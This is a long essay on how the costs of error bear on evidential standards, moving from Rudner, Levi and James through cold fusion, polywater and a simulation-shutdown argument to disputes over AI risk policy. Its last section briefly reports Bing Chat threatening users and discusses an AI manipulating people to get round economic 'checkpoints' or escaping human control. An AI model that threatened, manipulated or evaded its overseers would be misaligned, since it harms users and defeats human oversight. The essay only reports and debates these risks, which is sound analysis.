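### Levi: believing and acting are different decisions

The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi examined the view that accepting a hypothesis just means acting on it for some purpose. He held that scientists can also accept a hypothesis simply as true, and that the harm an error might do matters when they decide how to act but not when they decide what to believe.

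Scientists who want only the truth still have to decide how cautious to be. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) attributes to Levi the view that only scientific values, such as simplicity and the range of things a hypothesis explains, should guide the decision. Particle physicists' strict standard for announcing a discovery fits this view quite well, because a false discovery would mislead later research even if it harmed no one outside physics.

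Levi also proposed that when a test finds no significant effect, scientists should suspend judgement instead of concluding that no effect exists. This advice is useful for assessing risk. For example, toxicologists who find no significant increase in cancer at the lowest dose shouldn't infer that the dose is safe.

Douglas points out that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and may suffer if the statements are wrong. But making a public statement is an action, so Levi could agree that scientists should consider the harm an error could cause before they speak, while denying that it should change what they believe. This would remove some of his disagreement with Rudner, because announcing that a drug is safe, rather than believing it, is what puts patients in danger.

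### How high should the standard be?

If costs do affect the standard of evidence, someone has to decide by how much. Kaivanto and Steel use signal detection theory, a method that doctors apply to diagnostic tests, and show that the costs of the two errors aren't enough to set a standard. It also matters how common the condition is. If correct decisions cost nothing, it makes sense to treat a danger as real when

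probability of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't

is greater than

(cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed warning) × (chance that the danger is unreal ÷ chance that it is real)

where the last two chances are the ones before the evidence came in.

Suppose missing a real danger is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. If half of all proposed dangers are real, people should act unless the evidence is at least ten times as probable if the danger isn't real as if it is. If only one in 100 is real, they should act only when the evidence is more than 9.9 times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. So when most proposed dangers aren't real, it can make sense to demand good evidence before acting, even though missing a real one would be much worse than a false alarm.

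Uygun Tunç and Tunç object to changing scientific standards case by case. Researchers in the same field use the same significance level whatever their politics, which makes their results easier to compare and combine. Standards differ between fields, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute this to factors such as typical sample sizes and the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. Suppose that, to protect women's health, researchers raised the significance level from 5 to 9 per cent in studies of whether a drug causes breast cancer. They would report more false positives, so doctors would have less reason to believe any particular warning.

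This is a good reason to keep the standard in journals fixed. A doctor can still prescribe a different drug because of a result that falls just short of the standard. A shared standard also doesn't remove the trade-off between the two errors. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) gives the example of a student who applies the 5 per cent rule without understanding it. The rule doesn't reflect the student's values, but it may reflect those of the people who established it, who may have had quite different dangers in mind.

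### Value-neutral risk assessment

MacGillivray wants risk assessors to keep their values out of their estimates, so that officials can bring values in openly when they decide what to do. Assessors would try several models and several readings of unclear data, and report how much the result changes. For dioxin, they could give one estimate that assumes a threshold and another that doesn't, and repeat both with each of the three tumour counts.

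One of his reasons is that nobody can tell what harm an error would do without knowing how people will respond to the estimate. An exaggerated flood risk might lead a government to improve its evacuation plans, or to move a whole town unnecessarily. Regulators also rarely need a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". A US law, the Delaney Clause, bans any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Such absolute rules became hard to defend as chemists found far more carcinogens in food than they had expected, some much more potent than others. Regulators now rely less on these rules and mostly ask how large a risk is and what it would cost to reduce it.

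MacGillivray also thinks philosophers underestimate the harm of false positives. They tend to describe overregulation as a cost to industry alone, but a government that pays for an unnecessary precaution has less money for other ways to help people. It is also unclear why scientists should decide how to weigh one group's health against another's jobs, when they have no special moral expertise and don't represent the public.

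These arguments are strong when assessors have time and reasonable models, but speculative risks are harder. MacGillivray accepts that when models leave out important processes, calculating a single best policy is an act of faith. He suggests precautionary rules for some of these cases and policies that work fairly well across many possible outcomes for others. Assessors would also have to decide which models are plausible enough to include, and leaving out an alarming model has much the same effect as rejecting it. But if they publish the list of models, others can at least see what is missing.

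### James on the cost of doubt

William James asked what people lose by refusing to believe. His essay "The Will to Believe" (1896) was partly a reply to Clifford, who held that belief without sufficient evidence is always wrong. James observed that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. These aims can conflict, because someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. Magnus sees the same trade-off in the work of Rudner and Douglas, and calls the idea that every judgement involves it the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis.

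James thought people may let their hopes and needs decide what they believe when evidence can't settle the question and the choice meets three conditions:

- It is *live*: both possibilities seem to the person like things they could really believe.
- It is *forced*: there is no way to avoid choosing, because waiting has the same practical effect as one of the answers.
- It is *momentous*: the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high, and the decision is hard to reverse.

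The choice between going out with or without an umbrella isn't forced, because you can stay at home. An invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole is momentous. James's main case was religion, where he argued that if religious belief does people good, an agnostic who waits for proof misses the benefit just as an atheist does.

James was right that doubt can have consequences. If Clifford's shipowner suspends judgement about whether the ship is sound but lets it sail, the passengers are in as much danger as if he had believed it was. But on sailing day the owner has to decide only whether the ship sails, and Clifford himself allowed people to act without belief. Jeffrey similarly takes "faith" in Pascal's wager to mean committing oneself to a way of acting, not accepting a claim as true.

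Sometimes a belief affects what happens. In one of James's examples, a few bandits can rob a train because each passenger expects to be shot if they resist alone. If the passengers all believed that the others would join in, they would resist and the robbery would fail. Confidence might also help people cope with a disaster, but hope and fear do not affect whether a collider can make a dangerous black hole.

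The main objection to James is that neither hope nor fear is evidence. James asked why being fooled by hope should be so much worse than being fooled by fear. It may be no worse, but that is no reason to trust either. If an engineer is entitled to believe a reactor is safe because their career depends on it, a neighbour is entitled to believe it will explode because they are frightened for their children. James himself thought that scientists almost never have to decide a question before the evidence is in, so they should normally wait for it.

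Magnus distinguishes the consequences of wrongly believing a claim from the consequences of the claim being true. Only the first can affect how much evidence to demand for the claim. This keeps what is right in James and Rudner without allowing wishful thinking. Having cancer would be terrible, but that doesn't make it more or less likely that you have it. Wrongly believing that you are healthy could also be terrible, which is a good reason to get tested before ruling cancer out.

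People who raise their credence out of fear count the stakes twice. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.05 per cent chance of a disaster, and a precaution is worth buying only if the chance is above 0.2 per cent. That threshold is already low because the disaster would be so large. If someone also raises their credence to 1 per cent because the disaster would be so terrible, they will buy a precaution that costs four times as much as the loss it would prevent on average.

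### Does knowledge depend on the stakes?

Some philosophers think the stakes affect what people know. On this view, called pragmatic encroachment, two people can have the same evidence for a true belief while only the one with less to lose from being wrong knows that it is true. *Pragmatic Encroachment* compares this view with Rudner's argument and names Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley among its defenders.

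In a well-known example, you drive past your bank on a Friday afternoon and see a long queue. You remember that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so you think of coming back tomorrow. If nothing much depends on it, it seems natural to say you know the bank will be open. If you will lose your home unless you pay in a cheque by Saturday, it seems natural to say you don't know and should go in and check, even though your memory is just as good as in the first case.

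The argument behind the example is that if you know something, you can rely on it when deciding what to do. When your home is at stake, you can't rely on the bank being open, so you don't know that it will be. By the same reasoning, physicists might know that a collider is safe when they discuss it over lunch, but not when they are about to switch it on.

This view has strange results. A stranger in the bank with the same memory as you but no urgent bill would know that it opens on Saturday, while you wouldn't. You could lose knowledge by making a large bet and get it back by cancelling it. If all human life were at stake, it is hard to see what anyone would know. Critics can say instead that you do know when the bank opens, but that knowing isn't always enough reason to skip an easy check.

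This dispute makes limited difference to decisions about risk, because both sides can agree on the probability that the bank will be open, and both would tell you to check. Higher stakes might mean that someone no longer knows a collider is safe, but they aren't evidence that it is dangerous. If stakes do affect knowledge, officials would also need more evidence to know that an industry is dangerous when shutting it down over a false alarm would ruin a region.

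### The same danger on each view

Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe that breaks down spilled oil. Biologists think there is a 2 per cent chance that it would destroy the fisheries along a coast, a loss of $5 billion. Another year of trials in sealed tanks would cost $20 million and show whether the microbe is dangerous. The trials are worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 0.4 per cent (20 million ÷ 5 billion).

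| View | What the cost affects | Result at a credence of 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Rudner | How probable safety must be before scientists accept it | Safety is 98 per cent probable, below the 99.6 per cent required, so the biologists don't accept it |
| Jeffrey | The official's decision | The biologists report 2 per cent, and the official orders trials to avoid an expected loss of $100 million |
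| Levi | The official's decision | The biologists may believe the microbe is safe or suspend judgement, but the official orders trials either way |
| James | Whether it is reasonable to keep doubting | Trials are possible, so nobody is forced to form a belief yet |
| Pragmatic encroachment | Whether the official knows the microbe is safe | The official doesn't know, and orders trials |

Everyone recommends the trials, though for different reasons, and everyone would skip them if the chance of disaster were one in ten million. They agree easily here because the official knows both the probability and the costs. Which view one holds matters more when the person who judges the evidence and the person who makes the decision can't share everything they know.

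### Advising people who will bear the error

Suppose the official asks the biologists for a one-word answer, "safe" or "unsafe". Biologists who follow Levi and normally believe a hypothesis once it is 95 per cent probable might sincerely answer "safe". An official who took this as advice would release the microbe and accept an average loss of $100 million to save $20 million. Biologists who follow Rudner would refuse to call the microbe safe. Rudner's approach is better for a one-word answer, because the official will treat the word as a recommendation.

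Now suppose another coast has just had a large oil spill, and a year's delay there would cost $500 million. If the possible loss of fisheries is again $5 billion, the threshold is 10 per cent, so with a 2 per cent risk it makes sense to release the microbe immediately. Calling the microbe "unsafe" would be bad advice here, although it was good advice for the first coast. Jeffrey's approach is better in this case because people on both coasts can use the same 2 per cent estimate.

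Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgements. For example, an adviser who can't give a figure may have to describe a borderline risk as either "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and the choice could determine whether a ministry acts.

An error may also harm the adviser and the public differently. An adviser who fears looking foolish after a false alarm may demand too much evidence before warning, while one who fears blame may warn too readily. In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a government official told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, though an appeal court later acquitted the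 scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz suggests that seismologists in this position should give conditional advice. If they put the chance of a serious earthquake at 5 per cent, they could recommend leaving to anyone who thinks being caught at home would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing. The seismologists supply the probability, and residents decide how much each mistake matters to them.

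This works because each household can make its own decision. Nobody can opt out of a danger that threatens the whole planet, so one decision has to cover people who would weigh the two mistakes differently. Scientists can still report their estimate of the probability, but elected officials have a better claim than they do to decide how to weigh the two mistakes for everyone.

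## What doubt costs and what alarm costs

Officials weighing a missed warning against a false alarm need some idea of the harm each would do. Doubt can let a disaster happen or delay something useful. It can also discourage research that would have shown whether the doubt was justified, and this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees what the research would have found. Alarm makes people give up benefits and spend money to avoid dangers that don't exist, and it can stop research too.

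### The reputation trap

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes a "reputation trap", in which a topic becomes so disreputable that scientists damage their own standing by looking into it. Scientists outside the trap stay away, and those inside can't argue their way out because nobody trusts them. In 2012, while planning a Cambridge centre to study threats to human survival, Price told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of its subjects seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the centre mattered, since scientists might be neglecting serious risks.

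Price's main example is a possible benefit, but people can wrongly dismiss a benefit in the same way they dismiss a danger. In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap, clean energy. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and failed. Within months, most physicists considered "cold fusion" disreputable as well as false.

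Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that physicists made up their minds about cold fusion too quickly. Most of the laboratories that tried the experiment in 1989 had no detailed instructions, because Fleischmann and Pons had published only an incomplete description. In November of that year, a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy. Messinger and colleagues think the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence *against* it, because there was so much to gain. They call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased, and some of them work in the field.

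In 1994, the physicist David Goodstein described how isolation had affected cold fusion research. Refereed journals almost never published papers on the subject, so the papers escaped normal criticism. The researchers rarely criticised one another either, for fear of helping their opponents. The field's bad reputation therefore made the work worse, which gave outsiders a better reason to ignore it. In December 1993, Goodstein's friend Francesco Scaramuzzi told physicists in Rome about experiments in which extra heat appeared almost every time the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom. This might have explained the earlier failures. The audience listened politely but, in Goodstein's view, left feeling only sad that such a good scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion.

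If scientists expect to lose their reputations by reporting an effect, their silence is only weak evidence against it. But physicists also have other reasons to doubt cold fusion. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a reply to an essay by Price, points out that nobody has detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce.

Google later paid about 30 researchers to look for cold fusion again, and kept the programme confidential until 2019. They found no sign of it, though they learned more about metals that absorb hydrogen. They had trouble creating the conditions in which cold fusion is supposed to occur, so their result counts against it but doesn't rule it out.

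Price's own experience shows that keeping an open mind can lead to misplaced hope. In 2015 he was encouraged by the progress of Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. A year-long test didn't convince Rossi's American backers, who refused to pay an $89 million success fee. By 2019 Price had conceded that Rossi hadn't produced even fairly convincing evidence, and that there were signs of dishonesty.

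Price suggests that a 5 per cent chance of success would justify serious attention. His critics mostly accept the principle but think the chance is far lower, and the existence of a reputation trap can't settle that disagreement. Asking for convincing evidence against an idea doesn't settle how much to spend on it either. The 1989 panel opposed a special research programme but favoured modest support for well-designed experiments, which was reasonable because the experiments were cheap and had a small chance of an enormous benefit. A second panel gave similar advice in 2004. Some researchers complain that the money never came. If they are right, the field's reputation did more harm than the official reviews.

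### Lane's case against a taboo

Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, defends an idea with an even worse reputation, that an alien civilisation is active on Earth today. Lane wants academics to consider it alongside other explanations when they investigate strange sightings. Lane thinks a hypothesis is worth considering if it doesn't contradict well-established facts, isn't highly improbable for other reasons, and has some evidence in its favour that nobody has rebutted.

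Lane argues that Sagan's demand for extraordinary evidence doesn't apply, because the arrival of an alien spacecraft wouldn't overturn any scientific theory. People find such visits improbable partly because they imagine a crew making a long, expensive journey and then hiding badly. Lane suggests that a cautious civilisation would instead send small probes that copy themselves, watch for possible rivals and stay out of sight. Investigators have found ordinary explanations for perhaps 95 per cent of sightings, but Lane thinks we can infer little about the rest from this, since the sightings have no common cause.

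Lane uses rogue waves as an example of the harm a taboo can cause. Scientists long refused to believe sailors' reports of these enormous waves, which sank many ships. They changed their minds after one struck a Norwegian drilling platform with instruments on board in 1995. This is a good reason to listen to witnesses, but Lane chose a case in which the witnesses were right, so it doesn't show how often strange reports turn out to be true.

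A reviewer objected that such advanced spies would be unlikely to reveal themselves by accident. Lane answers that everyone makes mistakes, and that some appearances may be deliberate. But a hypothesis that allows for hiding, blunders and deliberate displays fits almost anything people might see, so few sightings can be strong evidence for it.

One of Lane's calculations also contains a mistake. Suppose an unexplained sighting is either a secret human aircraft, with a probability of 99 per cent, or something alien. Suppose too that governments always disclose such aircraft within 30 years, and are equally likely to do so in any of those years. Lane concludes that if 20 years pass without disclosure, the probability of aliens rises to 67 per cent. But a secret aircraft has a one in three chance of staying secret that long, so the odds in favour of an aircraft fall from 99:1 to 33:1, and the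 probability of aliens rises only to about 3 per cent.

Mistakes like this are easier to find when people discuss an idea openly. That is a reason to lift the taboo even if the idea is very probably false.

### Polywater

Polywater was a false alarm that scientists settled by experiment. In the early 1960s, the Soviet researcher Nikolai Fedyakin sealed water in glass tubes as thin as a hair. A few weeks later, the water had separated into two parts, the lower one denser than ordinary water. Boris Deryagin, who directed a chemistry institute in Moscow, gradually took over the research. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), his team found that the dense liquid froze at about −40°C and boiled at around 200°C. Deryagin came to believe that it was the most stable form of water, which would mean that any water it touched would eventually turn into it too.

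A British laboratory repeated the results, and American scientists took notice. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, an expert on identifying chemicals from their spectra, reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. His team proposed that the water molecules in the liquid had joined in a honeycomb pattern, and named it polywater.

That October, the physicist Frank Donahoe warned in *Nature* that polywater was the most dangerous material on Earth. He reasoned that once particles of it spread through the soil, "it will be too late to do anything" (quoted in Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp*). Members of the public wrote to Robert Stromberg, one of Lippincott's colleagues, accusing him of destroying the world. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was funding research to get ahead of the Soviet Union.

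Other scientists were less worried. Lippincott thought the danger slight, according to Time's *Unnatural Water*. *Polywater*, a Canadian government report by Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972), lists three replies to Donahoe in *Nature*. It also mentions the scientist Hildebrand's reply to the suggestion that silica, the main ingredient of glass, helps polywater form. If it does, Hildebrand said, it is hard to see why any ordinary water is left, since water and silica have been in contact for millions of years. Like the cosmic-ray argument about colliders, this argument relies on what has already happened in nature. It has a similar gap, because sand on a beach isn't the same as the inside of a newly made glass tube.

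At a conference in April 1970, Lippincott reported problems with impurities and difficulty repeating the earlier findings. Denis Rousseau, a scientist at Bell Labs, had aimed a laser at a polywater sample, which burned and turned brown, as pure water wouldn't. He later wrung the sweat out of a T-shirt after a handball game and found that its spectrum matched that of polywater. *Science* published this finding in January 1971. Manning and colleagues tried to make polywater in larger quantities and concluded that their samples were mainly dissolved silica. Deryagin held out for about two more years before accepting that impurities explained the results. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* reports that his team had found silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples.

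Hansson points out that if scientists had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to replicate the experiments, and we might still not know that polywater doesn't exist. This is a strong objection to a ban, because chemists had too little of the liquid to identify it easily, and a ban on making more would have delayed the analysis that ended the scare. A ban can last forever if it stays in place until someone proves the substance safe but allows nobody to study it.

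But Donahoe's letter didn't clearly ask for a ban. He wrote that scientists should "treat it as the most deadly virus until its safety is established". Laboratories study deadly viruses behind sealed doors and under strict rules. Under similar rules, Rousseau's work on polywater would have been slower and more expensive, but still possible.

Scientists spent millions of dollars on polywater, mostly because they hoped it was real rather than because they feared it. If governments had closed the laboratories out of fear, it would have cost far more.

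### When the test is the danger

Sealed doors help only if the danger would stay behind them. Greene considers an experiment that might end the world by succeeding. Some physicists have suggested that if our universe is a simulation, its space may be divided into a fine grid, which might leave traces in the energies of cosmic rays. Greene argues that it may be unwise to look for them. The argument has five premises:

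1. We may be living in an *ancestor simulation*, which a later stage of our own civilisation runs to recreate its past.
2. If so, the simulation is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment.
3. The researchers would want to know how history might have gone differently. If the people in the simulation discovered the truth and began to behave differently, most such studies would be ruined.
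4. Programmers today usually stop a program that has gone wrong and restart it, because this is simpler and safer than altering it. The simulators might do the same.
5. It is irrational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly improbable that it would destroy us.

Greene compares the experiment to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A click is weak evidence that the gun is empty, and a shot proves it was loaded but kills the player. Likewise, if physicists find no grid, we learn little, because the simulation may be too good for them to detect. Finding a grid would teach us more, but it might also get us shut down.

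Greene has a similar worry about building ancestor simulations ourselves. If simulated people could run simulations of their own, and so on, the original computer would soon be overloaded. The simplest safeguard is to stop any simulation whose inhabitants are about to start one. Being ready to start one would also be strong evidence that we are simulated, because it would show that civilisations can survive long enough to run simulations and want to run them. The risk of being shut down would therefore seem greatest just before we started one.

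In Greene's experience, the most common objection is that this argument is a version of Pascal's wager. Greene replies that it doesn't rely on infinite rewards or punishments, so people can debate the probabilities and potential losses in the ordinary way. That is true, but simulators might instead reward a civilisation for investigating its own world, so opposite risks could still cancel out, as with Pascal's mugger. Greene says that hoping for a reward resembles "speculative theology". Guessing how the simulators write programs is also speculative, though it is at least based on how people write them now.

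Another objection is that the argument would also count against every new technology, which adds work for the simulators' computer, and every philosophy paper about simulations, which may persuade more people that they live in one. Greene answers that most technologies add a limited amount of work, while simulations inside simulations could add an unlimited amount. The philosophy papers wouldn't spoil the simulators' research, because people in the original, unsimulated world would have written them too.

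A more serious problem is that simulators could protect their research by changing the cosmic-ray readings. Greene argues that large alterations, such as new laws of physics or new human desires, would make a simulation useless for research, but a few false readings would leave both the laws and the desires intact. Physicists who study cosmic rays for other reasons might also find the grid by accident, so avoiding deliberate tests would remove only part of the risk.

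We can't estimate the risk well enough to decide whether to run the experiment. Greene cites Bostrom's suggestion that there is about a one in three chance that we are in an ancestor simulation. Suppose that, if we are, the experiment has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it, and the simulators then have a one in ten chance of shutting us down. The total risk is one in 30,000. Greene thinks even a one in 100,000 chance of disaster would be too high for a collider unless the rewards were extreme, so on these figures physicists shouldn't run the experiment. But if the chances of discovery and shutdown were one in a million and one in 1,000, the total risk would be one in three billion, and nobody has evidence for one set of figures over the other. Greene has given physicists a good reason to consider the risk beforehand, but he hasn't justified a ban.

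### What a study is worth

Most studies can't destroy the world, and their value is easier to calculate. Suppose a danger has a 1 per cent chance of being real and, if real, would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A precaution costing 20 units would prevent this loss completely. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so it is better than paying 20 for the precaution.

With a perfect study, a buyer would pay for the precaution only if the danger is real. The average cost would then be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the study is worth up to 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. Even someone who is right not to buy the precaution without a study should therefore be willing to spend almost half its price to find out whether it is needed.

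Real studies are sometimes wrong. The table shows the average cost of buying the precaution only when the study reports a danger, excluding the price of the study.

| Chance of detecting a real danger | Chance of a false alarm | Average cost | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| 80% | 10% | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 30% | 10.1 | 0 |

The last study is worth nothing, even though it is right more often than not, because neither result would change the decision. The precaution is worth buying only if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent (20 ÷ 1,000), and an alarm from this study would raise that chance from 1 per cent to just under 2.

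Research is most valuable when acting and not acting look about equally good. If the chance of danger were exactly 2 per cent, doing nothing would cost 20 on average, the same as buying the precaution, and a perfect study would be worth 19.6. At 50 per cent, people without a study should buy the precaution, and the study would be worth 10 because it might show that they don't need to. At one in 10,000, the study would be worth only about 0.1.

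A study is worth less if the danger could strike before it is finished. Suppose the chance of danger is again 1 per cent, but a real danger has an even chance of striking before the study ends. A perfect study would then be worth half as much, or 4.9, and one that was certain to finish too late would be worth nothing. If a temporary pause costing 2 units prevented any loss during the study, the average cost would be 2 + 0.2 = 2.2, compared with 5.1 without the pause. The pause is therefore worthwhile, even though the permanent precaution isn't on present evidence.

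The same reasoning explains why Greene's experiment is different. In the other examples, the danger, if real, will strike whether or not anyone studies it. If only the experiment can provoke the simulators, people can avoid that danger by not running it, and they give up only the chance to satisfy their curiosity.

### Counting false alarms and missed warnings

If a precaution costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, acting on every warning is worthwhile when more than one in 50 is correct. We would therefore need to know how often past warnings have been right. For chemicals and other environmental hazards, Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner examined alleged false alarms in a 2007 review, and the European Environment Agency's "Late lessons" reports collect warnings that people were slow to heed. But calculating the rate would also require a count of all the other warnings.

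Choosing famous cases can mislead in either direction. Anyone who starts with disasters and looks for earlier warnings will often find them, so warnings will seem reliable. Price admits that far more fringe ideas have come to nothing than have won scientists' acceptance. Polywater is unusual among the failures because people still remember it.

Successful precautions can look like false alarms. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 10 are correct. Governments act on eight of the correct ones in time to prevent harm and ignore the other two. A historian who counts only the harm that occurred will conclude that two of the 100 warnings were right, when 10 were. To classify a case properly, the historian has to ask what would have happened without the precaution, and sometimes nobody knows.

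Even a good count for chemicals would be a poor guide to unprecedented dangers. Warnings about chemicals often begin with some evidence of harm, such as sick workers or tumours in laboratory animals, as with dioxin, while a warning about a collider begins with a theory. The success rate for chemical warnings would therefore probably be too high for collider warnings. But a missed warning about a chemical usually leaves people alive to ban it and learn from the mistake. The historical record can't include a missed warning that killed everyone, so it is of little use in estimating the harm from such a mistake.

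The record is more useful as a guide to how people behave. Companies may encourage doubt when they profit from a hazard, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels, and experts may ignore witnesses they consider unqualified, as they did with rogue waves. Neither habit depends on whether the danger is new. Polywater is a closer match to speculative risks than any pesticide is, because the warning came from theory and concerned the whole planet. Scientists showed within about 15 months that it was a false alarm, but only because they could make the substance and analyse it.

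## Demands for evidence in AI policy

Chemists ended the polywater scare by analysing the substance. Researchers can also examine today's AI systems, but the fear of losing control is mostly about more capable systems that nobody has been able to examine yet. Scientists, investors and politicians have therefore argued since 2023 about how much evidence governments need before they act.

### The dispute of 2023

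In the spring of 2023, many leading AI researchers issued public warnings. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a statement in May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature*'s editors responded with an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They thought such talk distracted people from real harms, and that it also suited technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

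In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied in July that *Nature*'s editors had ignored the consequences of being wrong. Price later expanded the reply into the essay "Big Bang, Low Bar". Without claiming that the danger was real, he argued that setting a possible catastrophe aside requires a far stronger case than discussing it. The editors hadn't assembled the expertise to make that case. Price thought influential journals had to take on part of the responsibility for hearing warnings about AI, since no institution yet had that job.

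Price's argument works well against the advice to stop talking about a danger, because talking is one of the least burdensome responses to it. The argument gives much less support to a pause in AI development, which would be far more burdensome, so a sceptic could consistently welcome the discussion and oppose the pause.

In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen called warnings about AI risk unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how we would know "when we are getting into a danger zone." He argued that fearing AI will decide to kill us is a category error, because AI is math and code and is no more alive than a toaster.

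A system would be dangerous, whether or not it was alive, if it acted in ways its operators didn't intend and couldn't stop, and people can look for early forms of that in any machine. Andreessen's first two questions concern falsifiability, which distinguishes scientific claims from other claims but doesn't show whether a claim is true. His third is more useful, because anyone who wants governments to act on a danger should be able to say what would show that it was getting closer.

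### The critics' case

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could conceivably cause human extinction but consider it very unlikely. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have a reason to keep us alive. That reason would disappear only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories could all run without people.

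Every large step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint", a visible sign that the danger had become more realistic. If governments gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction, that would be another. Richards and colleagues think these signs would give people time to react.

A checkpoint helps only if people are willing to stop when they reach it. Companies would profit from each step towards full automation, so they would have a reason to continue. An AI system might also get round the checkpoints by persuading people to do physical work for it. Richards and colleagues mention this possibility and recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation and building software to detect it.

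Their other main argument is that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems, so making extinction a global priority would leave less time to address surveillance, disinformation and biased software. Measures against extinction risks can also make other problems worse. Banning the open release of AI models might make it harder for a system to escape human control, but it would also make models less transparent and might protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction risks and object only to ranking them with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

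Some people compare the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. Society spends relatively little on guarding against asteroids because a large strike is so improbable. But astronomers can estimate that probability from craters and orbits, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. The comparison therefore assumes that an AI disaster is also improbable, which is the point in dispute.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic case for worrying about AI. In September 2024 they searched two large journal databases and found 233 results, which fell to 81 after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI in terms of consciousness or self-awareness, without showing that machines could have either. Others gave precise figures with little support. One suggested that AI agents built on language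 models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics on which AI development depends.

One exception was a paper by David Thorstad, who also criticised the "time of perils" hypothesis. Thorstad discussed the idea that AI will improve faster and faster until it surpasses humans in intelligence by as much as humans surpass mice. He called this an extraordinary claim that needs "correspondingly extraordinary evidence", and cited slowing progress in computer hardware as a reason for doubt.

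The review gives good reason to distrust many published numbers. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because Bareis and colleagues assessed how plausible the papers' assumptions were without testing them, and a danger can be real even if most papers about it are poor. They acknowledge that the databases don't cover every publication or point of view. Many experiments on AI models appear in preprints and company reports, which a search of journals can miss.

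Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on the conditions it would require. Chemists could have approached polywater this way, and people who take loss of control seriously can follow the same advice.

### How a high standard of evidence can hide risks

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests for some AI models and made companies legally liable. Members of Congress who opposed it wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

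Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, don't object to evidence. Their complaint is that if governments act only on strong evidence, they will neglect whichever risks are hardest to study. They give several reasons why the evidence about AI is lopsided:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
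- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but may miss subtler prejudices in the words it associates with that group.
- An unprecedented failure leaves no record in advance. The shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions of its own before the one that destroyed it.
- Technology companies pay for much of the research, and many academics have worked for them or taken their money.

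The first two problems affect present harms as much as speculative ones. For instance, the policy adviser Jacob Helberg dismissed worries about AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. *Nature*'s editors wanted more attention for harms of that kind, so a demand for overwhelming proof could undermine their own priorities as well as the ones they criticised.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. They print three unsigned passages urging caution, which are hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the 2024 letter about California's AI bill. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for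 scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

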